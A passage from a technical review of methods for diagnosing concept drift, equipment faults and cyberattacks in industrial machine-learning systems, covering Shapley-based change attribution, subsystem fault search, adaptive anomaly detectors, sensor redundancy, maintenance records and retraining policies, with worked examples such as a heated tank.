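The rest of the graph was much less accurate. On the original census data, the algorithm recovered 19 of 38 arrows, reversed nine and missed ten. On the school data, it recovered eight of 26, reversed 16, missed two and added three false ones. The school streams had 31 variables and 5,000 samples, while the census streams had 13 and about 48,800.

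The method could succeed despite these errors because it needs only the arrows that start at T, and strong, abrupt drift makes those easy to find. The algorithm had trouble with the direction of these arrows in the inflation test, but an engineer could set the directions in advance, since nothing in a plant can influence the date. The list of other variables that affect a drifting variable is less reliable because it depends on the rest of the graph.

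These results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on real machines. The data came from models without loops, so the method's main assumption held exactly, and the samples were independent. A plant has controllers, which create feedback loops, and its readings vary slowly, so successive samples are correlated. It also has conditions that no sensor measures.

### Dividing a change among mechanisms

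When several things have changed at once, engineers also need to know which change matters most. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) start from a known causal graph without loops. Each variable has a mechanism, the probability distribution of its values given its direct causes. To find which mechanisms have changed, they test whether a variable still depends on the time period once its direct causes are known. They then divide the total change among these mechanisms.

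In the trenching vehicle example, both invented changes could happen together, with more dense sand on the next route and worn nozzles. The graph has one arrow, from soil to load peaks, and so two mechanisms, which are the mix of soils and the chance of a peak in each soil.

| Mix of soils | Nozzles | Chance of a load peak |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Good | 3.6% |
| New | Good | 6.0% |
| Old | Worn | 6.0% |
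| New | Worn | 12.0% |

The chance of a peak has risen by 8.4 percentage points. If the calculation changes the route first, the route adds 2.4 points and the nozzles then add 6.0. In the opposite order, the nozzles add 2.4 points and the route 6.0. Budhathoki and colleagues remove this ambiguity with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. It averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders:

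contribution of j = average of [result with j changed − result just before j changed].

Here each mechanism gets (2.4 + 6.0) / 2 = 4.2 points. The contributions always add up to the total change, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero. A contribution can be negative if one change partly cancels another.

The answer depends on which quantity the engineer chooses to explain. Budhathoki and colleagues also divide the change in the whole joint distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(P_new / P_old) over the new data. This divergence is exactly the sum of one term for each mechanism, so it doesn't require averaging over orders. In the trenching example, the soil mix contributes 0.223 and the nozzles 0.031. By this measure, the soil mix accounts for about seven times as much of the change as the nozzles, although both contribute equally to the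 rise in load peaks.

A Shapley value is also not a measure of the benefit of a repair. New nozzles would reduce the chance of a peak on the new route from 12 to 6 per cent, a drop of 6 points, whereas their Shapley value is 4.2 points. To decide whether to replace them, the crew needs to compare the second and fourth rows of the table.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative to the Shapley value that changes the mechanisms one at a time, in causal order, and measures the effect of each change. In the example, it attributes 2.4 points to the route and 6.0 to the nozzles. For ten explanatory variables, it requires ten combinations of old and new mechanisms, compared with 2,048 for the Shapley value. But its result does not reflect how a mechanism's effect depends on which others have already changed.

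In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, go further. They argue that Shapley values give the wrong answer when the graph has a single causal order, because calculating them involves averaging over impossible orders. This argument is less convincing for a machine. Soil influences load peaks and not the reverse, but that does not determine whether the nozzles wore out before or after the vehicle reached the new route.

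Zhou and colleagues work with online-shopping data, but the practical problems they raise also apply to industrial plants. With 30 daily observations, the results were unreliable even when the causal graph was correct, and wrong or missing arrows in the graph led to the wrong causes being identified. For 34 variables and a year of daily data, one estimate took minutes, and confidence intervals took more than ten minutes. On real sales data, the Shapley method and a simpler breakdown of revenue identified different main causes for one vendor, and nobody knew the true cause.

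The original experiments by Budhathoki and colleagues were easier, using simulated systems of two to five variables in which each input simply added to the target. With 500 samples and shifts of between 1 and 5 units, linear regression recovered the contributions with an average total error of 0.29. A model that did not assume a straight-line relation was less accurate. Their real example compared the incomes of men and women in census data, so it does not test the method on equipment either.

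The method can also divide a model's loss of accuracy among the mechanisms, as *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) proposes. A mechanism gets no share of the loss if it has not changed or if its change never affects the model's performance. Suppose the trenching model still predicts a 2 per cent risk in loose sand and 10 per cent in dense sand. Its average squared error rises from 0.034 to 0.103, and the Shapley calculation assigns 51 per cent of the increase to the route and 49 per cent to the nozzles.

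Retraining would remove only about a tenth of the increase, not half. A retrained model would predict the correct 22 per cent risk in dense sand, but individual peaks would still be hard to predict. Replacing the nozzles would remove about 70 per cent of the increase.

For a single machine, *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) divides a change in output between the inputs and the mechanism. If the room around the heated tank cools from 20 to 15 °C and the insulation starts to leak 5 per cent more heat, heater power rises from 40k to 47.25k. The extra leakage adds 2k in the warmer room and 2.25k in the colder one, so its share is the average, 2.125k. The colder room accounts for the other 5.125k. The calculation assumes that the thermometers are correct and that the engineer knows both the old and the new relation between temperature and power.

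### Searching a graph of the subsystems

Engineers often know which parts of a plant can affect which others, even if they have no equations for these effects. *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Steude, 2025) uses this knowledge to search for faults. The work grew out of a project on the life-support system of the Columbus laboratory on the International Space Station, which records more than a thousand signals. When a fan assembly there develops a fault, the crew usually replaces the whole assembly, so identifying the subsystem is enough.

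The method needs data from normal operation, a list of which signals belong to which subsystem, and a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread. A neural network learns to reconstruct the normal signals, and a subsystem counts as abnormal when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Steude gives each subsystem its own part of the network, so that a fault in one does not distort the reconstruction of another. In a simulation with two subsystems, this design detected anomalies with F1 scores of 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 0.81 and 0.79 for a single network covering all signals.

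An abnormal subsystem may only be reacting to a fault elsewhere. The search therefore considers every subsystem from which arrows lead to an abnormal one, and scores it on four points:

- the share of the abnormal subsystems that it could have affected
- how closely they cluster around it, calculated as the number at distance d divided by d², for the d that gives the highest value
- whether it is abnormal itself
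- the length of the longest chain of abnormal subsystems that starts with it, as a share of all abnormal ones

The search selects the subsystems with the best weighted scores. If they cannot explain all the symptoms, it repeats the process for the rest.

An invented hydraulic system shows the calculation. A pump feeds a valve, the valve moves a cylinder, a controller measures the cylinder's position, and the controller drives the pump. The valve and the cylinder are abnormal. With equal weights, the scores are as follows:

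| Subsystem | Symptoms it could explain | Clustering | Abnormal itself | Chain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cylinder | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Pump | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Controller | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

If the search keeps only scores within 10 per cent of the best, it selects the valve. But a worn pump whose signals still look normal could have caused the same symptoms, in which case the search would be wrong. The engineer can lower the cut-off to half the best score, which adds the cylinder and the pump to the list.

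Steude tested the search on four faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a common benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. The search's list of possible sources included the true one every time, and in one case it also included a wrong one. But the symptoms came from a published analysis of the signals, not from the neural network, and three of the four faults were in the cooling system.

The complete method then had to find the sources of 11 deliberate attacks on the six-stage SWaT water-treatment testbed. It identified at least one attacked stage in eight cases. In four of these, it narrowed two or three abnormal stages down to the one attacked. Always naming the first stage would have been right in six cases, only two fewer, because six of the attacks involved that stage.

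A larger test used 100 randomly generated systems with up to 100 subsystems each. The list of suspects contained the true source in 82 cases, and in 30 of those it contained only the true source. It was shorter than the list of abnormal subsystems in 73 cases. In ten of the other 18 cases, where the list missed the source, the neural network did not recognise the faulty subsystem as abnormal. In the remaining eight, the network recognised the subsystem as abnormal but the search left it out. These systems were linear, and the graph was always correct.

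Each search uses only the symptoms present at one moment, so it doesn't take into account the order in which they appeared. That order would be useful evidence if, for example, the valve became abnormal an hour before the cylinder. When several subsystems had a fault at once, the method usually found only one of them.

### Required information and the effect of feedback

The methods differ mainly in how much an engineer must know beforehand.

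| Method | Required information | Result | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a before-and-after classifier | Time of the change; readings from both periods | Ranking of sensors | Allowed, but a controller can move the visible change to another signal |
| Time as a node | Many dated samples of all the relevant variables | Variables whose rules changed | Not allowed |
| Shapley attribution | Causal graph; data from both periods | Share of the change for each mechanism | Not allowed |
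| Subsystem search | Normal data; list of signals by subsystem; fault graph | List of suspected subsystems | Allowed, but less informative |

Treating each moment separately removes a loop from a causal graph only if readings are taken more often than the controller reacts. If a heater responds within a minute but the log contains only hourly averages, temperature and power influence each other within one entry, and a graph without loops cannot show both influences.

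The subsystem search accepts loops, but they weaken its first criterion, which scores each part by the symptoms it could explain. In the hydraulic example, every part can affect every other part, so all four get the full score.

In the heated tank, all four methods can point to the wrong part. Suppose the log contains the tank reading, the room temperature and the heater power, and the tank thermometer starts to read 2 °C low. The controller keeps the reading at 60 °C, so only the power changes in the log.

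- A before-and-after classifier relies on heater power, because nothing else reveals the date.
- In the graph with time as a node, an arrow runs from T to heater power.
- Shapley attribution assigns the whole rise to the mechanism that determines heater power from the two temperatures.
- The subsystem search, with a loop from thermometer to heater to water and back, gives the heater a score of 0.75 and the thermometer 0.50.

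The sensor tests by Vaquet and colleagues did not cover faults that a controller reacts to. In their model, a faulty sensor affects only its own reading.

Even if the tank has a second thermometer that the controller does not use, the PC algorithm might miss the fault. The algorithm removes the link between two variables if they are independent, and the controller has made the first thermometer's reading independent of the date by holding it at 60 °C. Komnick and colleagues' proof does not cover such cases, because it assumes that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

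An engineer who knows that the water temperature determines the first thermometer's reading can apply Budhathoki and colleagues' test to that one mechanism. The first thermometer now reads 2 °C lower than it used to for the same value on the second.

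## Separating drift from faults and attacks

Suppose the second thermometer shows that the water is 2 °C warmer than the first one reads. The first thermometer may have aged, or someone may have altered its reading on the way to the controller. Replacing the thermometer would fix the error only if it had aged. If both thermometers gave the same reading and heater power had risen only because the room was colder, nothing would need repair, though engineers might have to update the model.

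Ordinary change calls for an update, a fault calls for repair and an attack calls for defence, but all three can first appear as a shift in the data. *MORA* (2026) explains that drift and anomalies look alike to a detector at first because both depart from the normal behaviour it has learned. In Klymenko's examples of misdiagnosis, a technician is sent to a working sensor, and operators react to a process change that never happened. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault may leave the system vulnerable after it recovers. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that faults and attacks can also occur together and mask each other.

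### The dilemma of an adaptive detector

A detector with a fixed reference raises false alarms when the plant changes normally. A detector that keeps updating its reference can learn a fault, or an attacker's slow manipulation, as normal behavior.

Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated mill that rolls steel strip thinner in four stages. They trained four standard anomaly detectors on data from the mill's main product, then tested them on data from three other products and a bearing failure. All four tended to classify both the new products and the failure as anomalies.

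Their own method retrains a classifier after each change and uses Shapley values to measure how much it relies on each signal. During the failure, the values for motor current and torque at the damaged stage differed clearly from those for healthy products. However, a steel expert had already named current and torque as the signals to watch. An automatic check of the Shapley values also raised alarms, probably false, for torque at two other stages. An operator makes the final decision, also looking at the raw signals and recent repairs. Gradual changes remain an unsolved problem for the method.

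Earlier research had mostly treated drift and anomalies separately. Drift detectors typically assume that anomalies are negligible, according to *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, while many anomaly detectors assume that normal patterns stay the same. The 2024 review *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* gathered 397 papers from 2013 to November 2023 and analysed 65 of them (47 research papers and 18 surveys). By its criteria, an adaptive detector should process data almost in real time and have a defined way of updating its model, but most of the studies dealt with only one of these requirements. The review lists a lack of continual learning as a weakness of three of its four power-grid studies, so those detectors were adaptive only in a limited sense.

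The review distinguishes blind adaptation, which updates a model regularly, from informed adaptation, which updates it only after a signal such as a drift alarm. Neither resolves the dilemma, because blind adaptation learns from whatever the latest data contain, and a drift alarm does not show whether the change is harmless.

### The trade-off on plant data

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured the trade-off with five existing detectors on recordings from three industrial testbeds, including SWaT. At each moment they calculated

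e = ½ · (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

where r contains the differences between the readings and the detector's expectations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these differences in normal operation. A deviation counts for more if the quantity normally varies little. The fixed version keeps μ and Σ from the training data and raises an alarm when e exceeds the level that 99 per cent of normal training values stayed below.

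The adaptive version recalculates μ and Σ every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier, and sets its alarm threshold from recent data too. To avoid learning an attack, it skips the recalculation if more than 20 per cent of the last hour's values were unusually high, but it never skips for more than 24 hours in a row. The table gives the results for SWaT.

| Detector | Attack time detected, fixed | False alarms in normal time, fixed | Attack time detected, adaptive | False alarms in normal time, adaptive |
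|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% | 80% | 35% | 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% | 79% | 71% | 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% | 78% | 7% | 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% | 80% | 40% | 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% | 1.3% | 5% | 1.2% |

The high detection rates of the first four fixed detectors are little evidence that they can recognise attacks, because a detector that raised alarms at random 80 per cent of the time would also cover 80 per cent of the attack time. Adaptation removed most of their false alarms, but three of the four then missed most of the attack time. Adaptation also removed most of GeCo's detections, with almost no benefit because GeCo had few false alarms to begin with.

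One attack on SWaT lasted ten hours, which probably explains much of this loss. If the hourly updates continue during such an attack, then after seven hours half of the 12-hour window is attack data, and by the end three quarters is. The rule for skipping updates helps only if the detector responds strongly to the attack. The rule raised FuSAGNet's AUC from 0.71 to 0.92 but did not change the AUC of TranAD or GeCo.

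Adjusting fewer parameters sometimes works better. When Shi and colleagues kept NSIBF's μ and Σ fixed and adapted only its alarm threshold, NSIBF detected 71 per cent of the attack time with 3.3 per cent false alarms.

They also tested a way to decide whether to update at all. It takes the median of e in each hour, then the median of these hourly values. The detector updates if the result is more than ten times the value expected in normal operation, and keeps its old reference if the result is less than three times that value. Across the 15 combinations of detector and testbed, this rule gave an average AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating.

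This supports selective updating, but the calculation used each complete recording, which an operator would not have at the time. The rule also transferred poorly to short batches in a chemical plant, where only five of the 17 recommended updates improved detection. A long attack can also raise the median, so a high median doesn't show that the change is harmless.

A small amount of abnormal training data can spoil a detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack data from SWaT to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors. Adding attack samples equal to 1 per cent of the normal ones cut the F1 score of a recurrent neural network from 0.88 to 0.44, and that of a nearest-neighbour method from 0.85 to about 0.34. The nearest-neighbour method accepts a reading that lies close to five training examples,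 so a few stored attack samples can make similar ones look normal.

The score for principal component analysis, which summarises how the readings vary together, fell by at most 0.045, even with 10 per cent added. But it scored only 0.81 on clean data, so an engineer who chose it for its stability would give up some accuracy.

The added samples could come from moments just before or after the test samples, which probably exaggerates the damage for an entirely new attack. This is realistic, however, for a detector that adapts during a long fault, because the detector learns from the early hours of the same fault.

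### A robot that changes its program

Kermenov, Nabissi and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection and Concept Drift Adaptation for Dynamic Systems*, tried to separate new working conditions from degradation in a collaborative robot, an industrial arm designed to work near people. Such a robot may run several programs in a day, each with different movements and loads. The researchers treat a change of program as drift and a mechanical defect as an anomaly. Their method has four steps:

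1. During normal work, a neural network learns to convert each 3.8-second stretch of joint positions and torques into a list of numbers z that follows a standard normal distribution.
2. In operation, the system calculates the score √(zᵀz), the distance of z from the centre of that distribution. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system concludes that the program has changed and retrains on the new data.
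3. If the score stays below the threshold, the system compares a joint's torque with a stored recording of the same movement, after lining the two up in time.
4. If the average difference over five seconds exceeds a second threshold, the system reports a fault.

The researchers set the first threshold 7 per cent above the highest score they observed in normal work. No stretch of the original program exceeded it, with or without a simulated fault, but 12 of 67 stretches of the new program did. They consider this sufficient because one detection is enough to start retraining and the two programs share some movements. But until the first detection, the system compares the new program's torque with the old recording and could report a fault that does not exist.

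The network's training may also contribute to the low number, because it rewards only standard normal outputs, not preserving differences between movements. Unfamiliar movements therefore get a high score only if the network happens to handle them badly.

The experiment is a proof of concept on one robot with two programs and about five minutes of data. The researchers simulated the fault, rather than using a worn joint, by adding random increments of about 10 per cent to the recorded torque of the first joint. Real friction opposes movement in both directions, so its effects could partly cancel in the five-second average when the joint swings back and forth.

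The order of the steps is also risky, because a fault severe enough to push the score over the first threshold would count as a new program, and the system would learn it as normal. A heavier load in the same program is also hard to distinguish from wear, because both raise torque in much the same way. The new program in the test changed the path, speed and load together, so the results do not show how the method would handle a change of load alone.

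### Redundant sensors

A single sensor's readings cannot distinguish a real change from a sensor bias without an independent reference. Klymenko proves that this also holds for slow drift, as long as the process could plausibly change at that rate. In simulations with one sensor, Klymenko's method attributed 176 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the process and only two to the sensor. A detector that updated itself after every supposed process change would have learned to treat most of these faults as normal.

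A second sensor that measures how fast the true value changes can show whether the process has moved or the first sensor has drifted. Adding up the second sensor's readings gives the total change since the start. This total follows the first sensor's readings if the process has moved, but a gap opens between them if the first sensor has drifted. With the second sensor, Klymenko's method attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts correctly. For the slowest drift in the test, 0.02 noise standard deviations per reading, the gap reaches three times its random error after about 180 readings.

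The simulation assumes that the second sensor never fails. If it had a constant error of 0.02 per reading, the same gap would appear even with an accurate first sensor. A disagreement between two sensors therefore does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote fails if two sensors share a cause of error, such as the same heat or the same faulty firmware. Deliberate interference can also affect several sensors. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* that neither combining sensors nor closed-loop control fully protects a system against false readings.

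### Physical laws

A reading can also be physically impossible. The level in a tank cannot rise faster than the pump fills it, so a faster jump must come from the sensor or the data connection. Klymenko's method uses such a limit to recognise sudden sensor offsets. In the simulated tank, it attributed 24 per cent of detected offsets to the instrument when the offsets were twice the noise level, and at least 97 per cent when they were five times that level or more. Without the limit, it correctly attributed none of the offsets in the main test.

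The method depends on an accurate speed limit, though. When Klymenko added artificial events to recordings from a real water-circulation rig, the background sometimes moved faster than the assumed limit. The method then wrongly attributed 24 of 112 detected process shifts to the instrument, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. Slow drift also stays under the limit, however large it becomes.

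Conservation laws can reveal errors that develop slowly. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and the meters show 10 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 8 flowing out. The level should rise by 1 metre an hour. If the gauge shows a rise of only 0.8 metres an hour, 0.4 cubic metres an hour are unaccounted for. The gauge or a flow meter may be wrong, or the tank may be leaking, but the balance alone cannot show which.

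Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* that a check at the controller, which compares readings with the response its commands should produce, misses false data that fit the physical model. They add a check at the plant that compares the commands that arrive with those the controller should have sent. Altered messages will usually cause a mismatch in this second check, but a worn pump will not. They tested the method only in simulation and with linear equations, and it requires a trustworthy computer at the plant.

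### Logs and timing

Maintenance logs can supply evidence that the sensor readings lack. If current and torque change just after a bearing is replaced, the new bearing is a likely cause. But a log may omit small adjustments or give the date of a repair but not the time, and a repair can itself introduce a fault.

Software logs can help separate faults from attacks. Ahsan and colleagues study systems that manage solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. They trace how measurements pass through the control software and become commands, then compare the events logged during a failure with patterns typical of particular faults and attacks. Teams of analysts currently do much of this work by hand. The evidence so far is five case studies, one of which examines how the method can reach the wrong conclusion. Missing or altered logs would weaken the analysis.

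An exact repeat of an earlier stretch of noisy readings suggests a problem in the data connection, because real noise almost never repeats itself. Klymenko's method detected 99 per cent of such repeats in simulation but only 64 per cent in recorded signals. Some of the real sensors rounded their values, which makes repeats normal, so the method had to switch this check off for them.

The speed of a change is a less reliable clue to its cause. In the simulated rolling mill, the bearing failure began as suddenly as each switch to a new product, and the change detector responded to all of them within 50 readings. Gradual changes are also ambiguous, since an attacker's slow manipulation can produce the same pattern as an ageing sensor.

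## Records, interfaces and responses after an alarm

Engineers can use maintenance and software logs to distinguish between causes that fit the same sensor readings, but only if the logging started before the drift did. For example, an engineer who lowers a second thermometer into a heated tank today can check how accurate the first one is now, but not how accurate it was last spring.

### What to record before a drift

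| Record | Example for the tank | Explanation it can support or weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the training data | Room at 15 to 25 °C, set point at 55 to 65 °C | Unfamiliar conditions |
| Sensor calibrations | Error before and after each adjustment | A sensor fault |
| Replaced parts | New heating element, with type and date | A change in the equipment |
| Software and encoding | Firmware version, units, averaging time | A change in what a reading means |
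| Model versions | Training period and dates in service | A change in the model itself |

Records of the training data should show which combinations of input values occurred, not only the lowest and highest value of each input. If the crew used the 65 °C set point only in summer, the training data contain no example of a 65 °C tank in a cold room, even though both values lie within their ranges.

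A technician who calibrates a sensor should record its error before correcting it. Suppose the tank thermometer was accurate on 1 March and read 2 °C low on 1 September. If it drifted steadily, it read about 1 °C low on 1 June, and an engineer can correct the summer's data accordingly. If the error appeared all at once, that correction would be wrong, so the engineer also needs to know whether heater power rose gradually or suddenly.

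All the records should use the same clock. Suppose the plant's database shows a step in heater power at 12:10 universal time, and the maintenance diary shows a firmware update to the thermometer at 14:05 Central European summer time. The update took place five minutes before the step, at 12:05 universal time, but anyone who compared the times without converting them would think it came too late to be the cause.

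Accurate times also let an engineer search a shorter period before a change, which is less likely to contain an unrelated event. If a plant logs an average of two unrelated events a week at random moments, there is a 25 per cent chance that at least one falls in the 24 hours before a given step, but only a 1.2 per cent chance for the hour before it. The period should be measured back from the start of the change, which the engineer has to estimate from the data because the alarm may come much later.

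### One alarm, with and without records

Suppose the tank's power model raises an alarm. The thermometers read 60 °C in the water and 20 °C in the room, as usual, but the heater uses 5 per cent more power than the model predicts.

Without records, the engineers can't rule out a fault in either thermometer, the insulation or the heater, or a change to the model or its data. They can wait for a colder room or take the tank out of service for a cooling test. They may also retrain the model, which would stop the alarm but leave any fault in place.

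With records, they can narrow the search first:

1. The same model has been in service for eight months, so a new version is not the cause.
2. Its training data include many hours with a 60 °C tank in a 20 °C room, so the conditions are familiar.
3. A technician checked the room thermometer last week, but nobody has checked the tank thermometer for ten months.
4. Nobody has worked on the heater or the insulation this year. This is weak evidence, because both can fail without anyone touching them.
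5. The tank thermometer received new firmware five minutes before the power rose.

The engineers therefore first put a reference thermometer in the water. If it reads 62 °C, the tank thermometer is wrong and the firmware is the likely reason. If it reads 60 °C, they can check the heater and the insulation. The records help them choose which test to do first, but they still need the measurement. If the thermometer had aged slowly, the log would have contained no event linked to the fault, and the thermometer's calibration history would be the main clue.

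### An interface description for learned components

Engineers who reuse a part in another system rely on its interface control document, which lists what the part needs and what it exchanges with other parts. Shadab and Salado propose a version for components that contain AI, which starts from what these documents usually cover. For hardware, they describe the signal (information, energy or material) and how it travels. For a temperature reading, that includes how bits map to degrees, the communication protocol, the voltages and the connector pins. For software, they describe the properties other programs can observe, the operations the component offers, the events it generates and the constraints on its use.

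Shadab and Salado add the contents of a model card, a short document that Google researchers devised to describe a model's intended use, training data and measured performance. They also add entries about behaviour in a changing system, including:

- how other parts filter or transform the environment before the component receives it
- what kinds of change may occur, and what is uncertain about them
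- what feedback the component needs in order to adapt
- how it handles noise and how sensitive it is to changes
- how engineers verified it
- whether it is prone to concept drift, or to losing what it learned earlier when it learns from new data

The first of these entries is the most useful for tracing drift. If the document states the averaging time of a vibration signal, for example, an engineer can see that new firmware with a different averaging time breaks the model's assumptions.

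The table's entry on kinds of change uses Shadab and Salado's eight combinations, in which the state, mechanism and agent are each either known or unknown. It applies them to an invented case in which a firmware update (the agent) installs a new conversion table (the mechanism), which makes a thermometer read 2 °C low (the change of state).

| State | Mechanism | Agent | What the engineers know |
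|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Known | The update installed a new table, which lowers readings by 2 °C |
| Unknown | Known | Known | The update installed a new table, but nobody has measured its effect |
| Known | Known | Unknown | A new table lowers readings by 2 °C, but nobody knows where it came from |
| Known | Unknown | Known | Readings fell by 2 °C with the update, but its notes do not explain why |
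| Known | Unknown | Unknown | A reference thermometer reveals an error of 2 °C, with no explanation |
| Unknown | Unknown | Known | Someone updated the firmware |
| Unknown | Known | Unknown | The table differs from the one on file |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody suspects the thermometer |

When the engineers have only an alarm from the power model, the last row of the table applies. The sixth row applies once they check the software log, and the fourth applies once they also check the reference thermometer.

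Shadab and Salado report no trial of the template. Some entries, such as the component's "degree of flexibility", have no unit or scale, so two suppliers could describe the same component differently. An interface document describes a component at one point in time, so a plant would still need a dated log of later changes.

### What operators use and what tools leave out

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring that used context, meaning any information besides a model's inputs, predictions and labels. Thirteen of the studies divided the data into meaningful groups, eleven checked values against known limits or relations, and ten used outside conditions such as the weather or the time of day. Only four used notices of changes to the software that supplies the data, and only three traced a model's inputs back through the processing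 steps. These last two are the kinds of context that would reveal an encoding change.

Leest and colleagues illustrate their approach with an invented web shop, whose model predicts which customers are about to leave so that the shop can send them offers. In one week the number of offers rises by 22 per cent. The true outcomes arrive a month late, so the team cannot check the model's accuracy, but it finds that the model's measure of customer activity has dropped. Neither holidays nor the customers' ages explain the drop, which is the same in every customer group. The team traces the measure back to a table of visits and finds a message about new tracking software. The software leaves an old field empty in about 35 per cent of records, which the shop's own program then discards. When the team repeats the calculation with data from before the update, the results return to normal.

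The case closely resembles the thermometer's firmware update, but an invented example cannot show how often such a search succeeds. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested whether their framework leads to better alerts or faster diagnosis. They also acknowledge that it fits machines awkwardly. A robot's broken wheel, for example, counts as a change in the natural environment because the wheel is outside the software that runs the model. Most of the studies they reviewed described events without modelling how those events unfold over time.

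According to the survey, engineers often write monitoring rules from their own judgement and document them only in chat messages or personal notes. TensorFlow Extended and MLflow, two common platforms for managing models, only partly solve this problem because they store context with a particular dataset, model or run. A thermometer in a plant may outlast ten models, so its calibration history should not belong to any of them. Leest and colleagues propose a permanent map of the system in which each element has its own entry.

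*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, which covers 136 academic and industry sources, found that most approaches monitor the model without much regard for the system around it. Specialised machine-learning tools often do not monitor operations and infrastructure, so operators use separate tools for that. Only one source tracked a model's age, and only one tracked how often a team went back to an earlier version. About 13 per cent of the sources evaluated their methods in industry, so there is little evidence of how well most of these methods work outside the laboratory.

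### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response | Further step |
|---|---|---|
| A reference reveals a stable sensor error | Recalibrate the sensor | Correct or exclude the readings it took while it was wrong |
| A part has failed or worn past its limit | Repair or replace it | Check whether the model had learned from the worn part |
| The plant or its use has changed for good, and the sensors are accurate | Retrain the model | Collect labels from the new conditions |
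| The errors began with a new model version | Restore the earlier version | Check that it suits the present equipment and units |
| Wrong outputs could cause harm before anyone finds the cause | Fall back to a conventional controller | Check the sensors it relies on |

Switching to fixed rules or a standby controller often has to come before diagnosis, because diagnosis takes time. In studies of automated driving that Leest and colleagues reviewed, fixed rules override the model's control decisions in certain conditions, for example by setting the permitted speed according to rainfall. A standby controller should keep its output matched to the current command before it takes over, because otherwise the switch may jolt the equipment.

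A conventional controller helps only if the learned component is at fault. In the tank, a simple thermostat connected to the faulty thermometer would also heat the water to 62 °C. The operator would have to connect the thermostat to the second thermometer or switch the heater off.

Restoring an earlier model can also be right when an old condition returns, such as winter demand. But the old model may no longer match the data. If it was trained on flow in litres per second and the plant now records cubic metres per hour, a flow of 10 litres per second would reach the model as 36.

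Retraining comes after the sensor checks, because it can fit the model to a faulty sensor's readings or an attacker's data. After virtual drift, retraining can also waste labels, as in Oda's tests.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

*Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift* (Poenaru-Olaru, 2026) compares two retraining policies for a model that forecasts the processor and memory use of computers at ING, a Dutch bank. Under the first policy, the bank retrained the model every month. The second used a drift detector that compares features of the latest two weeks with those of an eight-week reference. If the detector had raised an alarm by the end of a week, the model was retrained on all available data.

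Across 16 series of measurements from eight machines, the alarms reduced the number of retrainings by 50 to 67 per cent. Forecast accuracy improved for seven series, fell for eight and stayed the same for one. The largest improvement was 6.7 per cent and the largest loss was 19.2 per cent. On average, the error rose by only 0.8 per cent, and all of this rise came from one machine.

That machine's load changed suddenly and briefly. After each alarm, the detector pauses until it has collected enough new data, so it probably missed some of these changes. A pump that runs in short bursts could cause the same problem. Monthly retraining doesn't depend on an alarm, so it can limit the damage when a detector fails.

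Poenaru-Olaru also found that models that detect anomalies in computer systems did slightly better when retrained on a schedule than when retrained after alarms. For models that predict failures, retraining after alarms could reduce the number of retrainings without loss of accuracy, but the best drift detector depended on the dataset. Retraining only on recent data used less energy than retraining on the full history and made little difference to accuracy.

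The true load of a computer becomes known without human work, so the saving at ING was in computing. Where people have to supply the labels, the detector's own needs matter too. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed a detector called CDSeer at the telecommunications company Ericsson to reduce this work. It works as follows:

1. It sorts the latest 1,000 samples into groups of similar ones.
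2. An expert labels one sample from each group, and may swap it for another in the same group that is easier to label.
3. An algorithm spreads these labels to similar samples and trains a second model on them.
4. A Page-Hinkley test raises an alarm if the second model disagrees with the model in service more often than before.

Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer on a month of router data, where the task was to predict congestion in the next hour. Equipment upgrades had caused two real drifts. The table compares CDSeer with a Page-Hinkley test that received every label and with ECHO, an older method that requests labels when the model's confidence is low.

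| Detector | Samples labelled | Alarms that were correct | Drifts detected | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 96.6% |
| Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% | 97.9% |
| ECHO | 48.1% | 14% | 100% | 94.6% |
| CDSeer | 0.6% | 71% | 100% | 96.8% |

CDSeer needed about 280 labels, compared with about 22,000 for ECHO. The accuracy figures are less informative, because congestion occurred in fewer than 4.1 per cent of the samples. A model that never predicted congestion would have been right about 96 per cent of the time. The detection rates are also uncertain, because there were only two drifts. On job records from Google's computers, CDSeer found only 36 per cent of the drifts.

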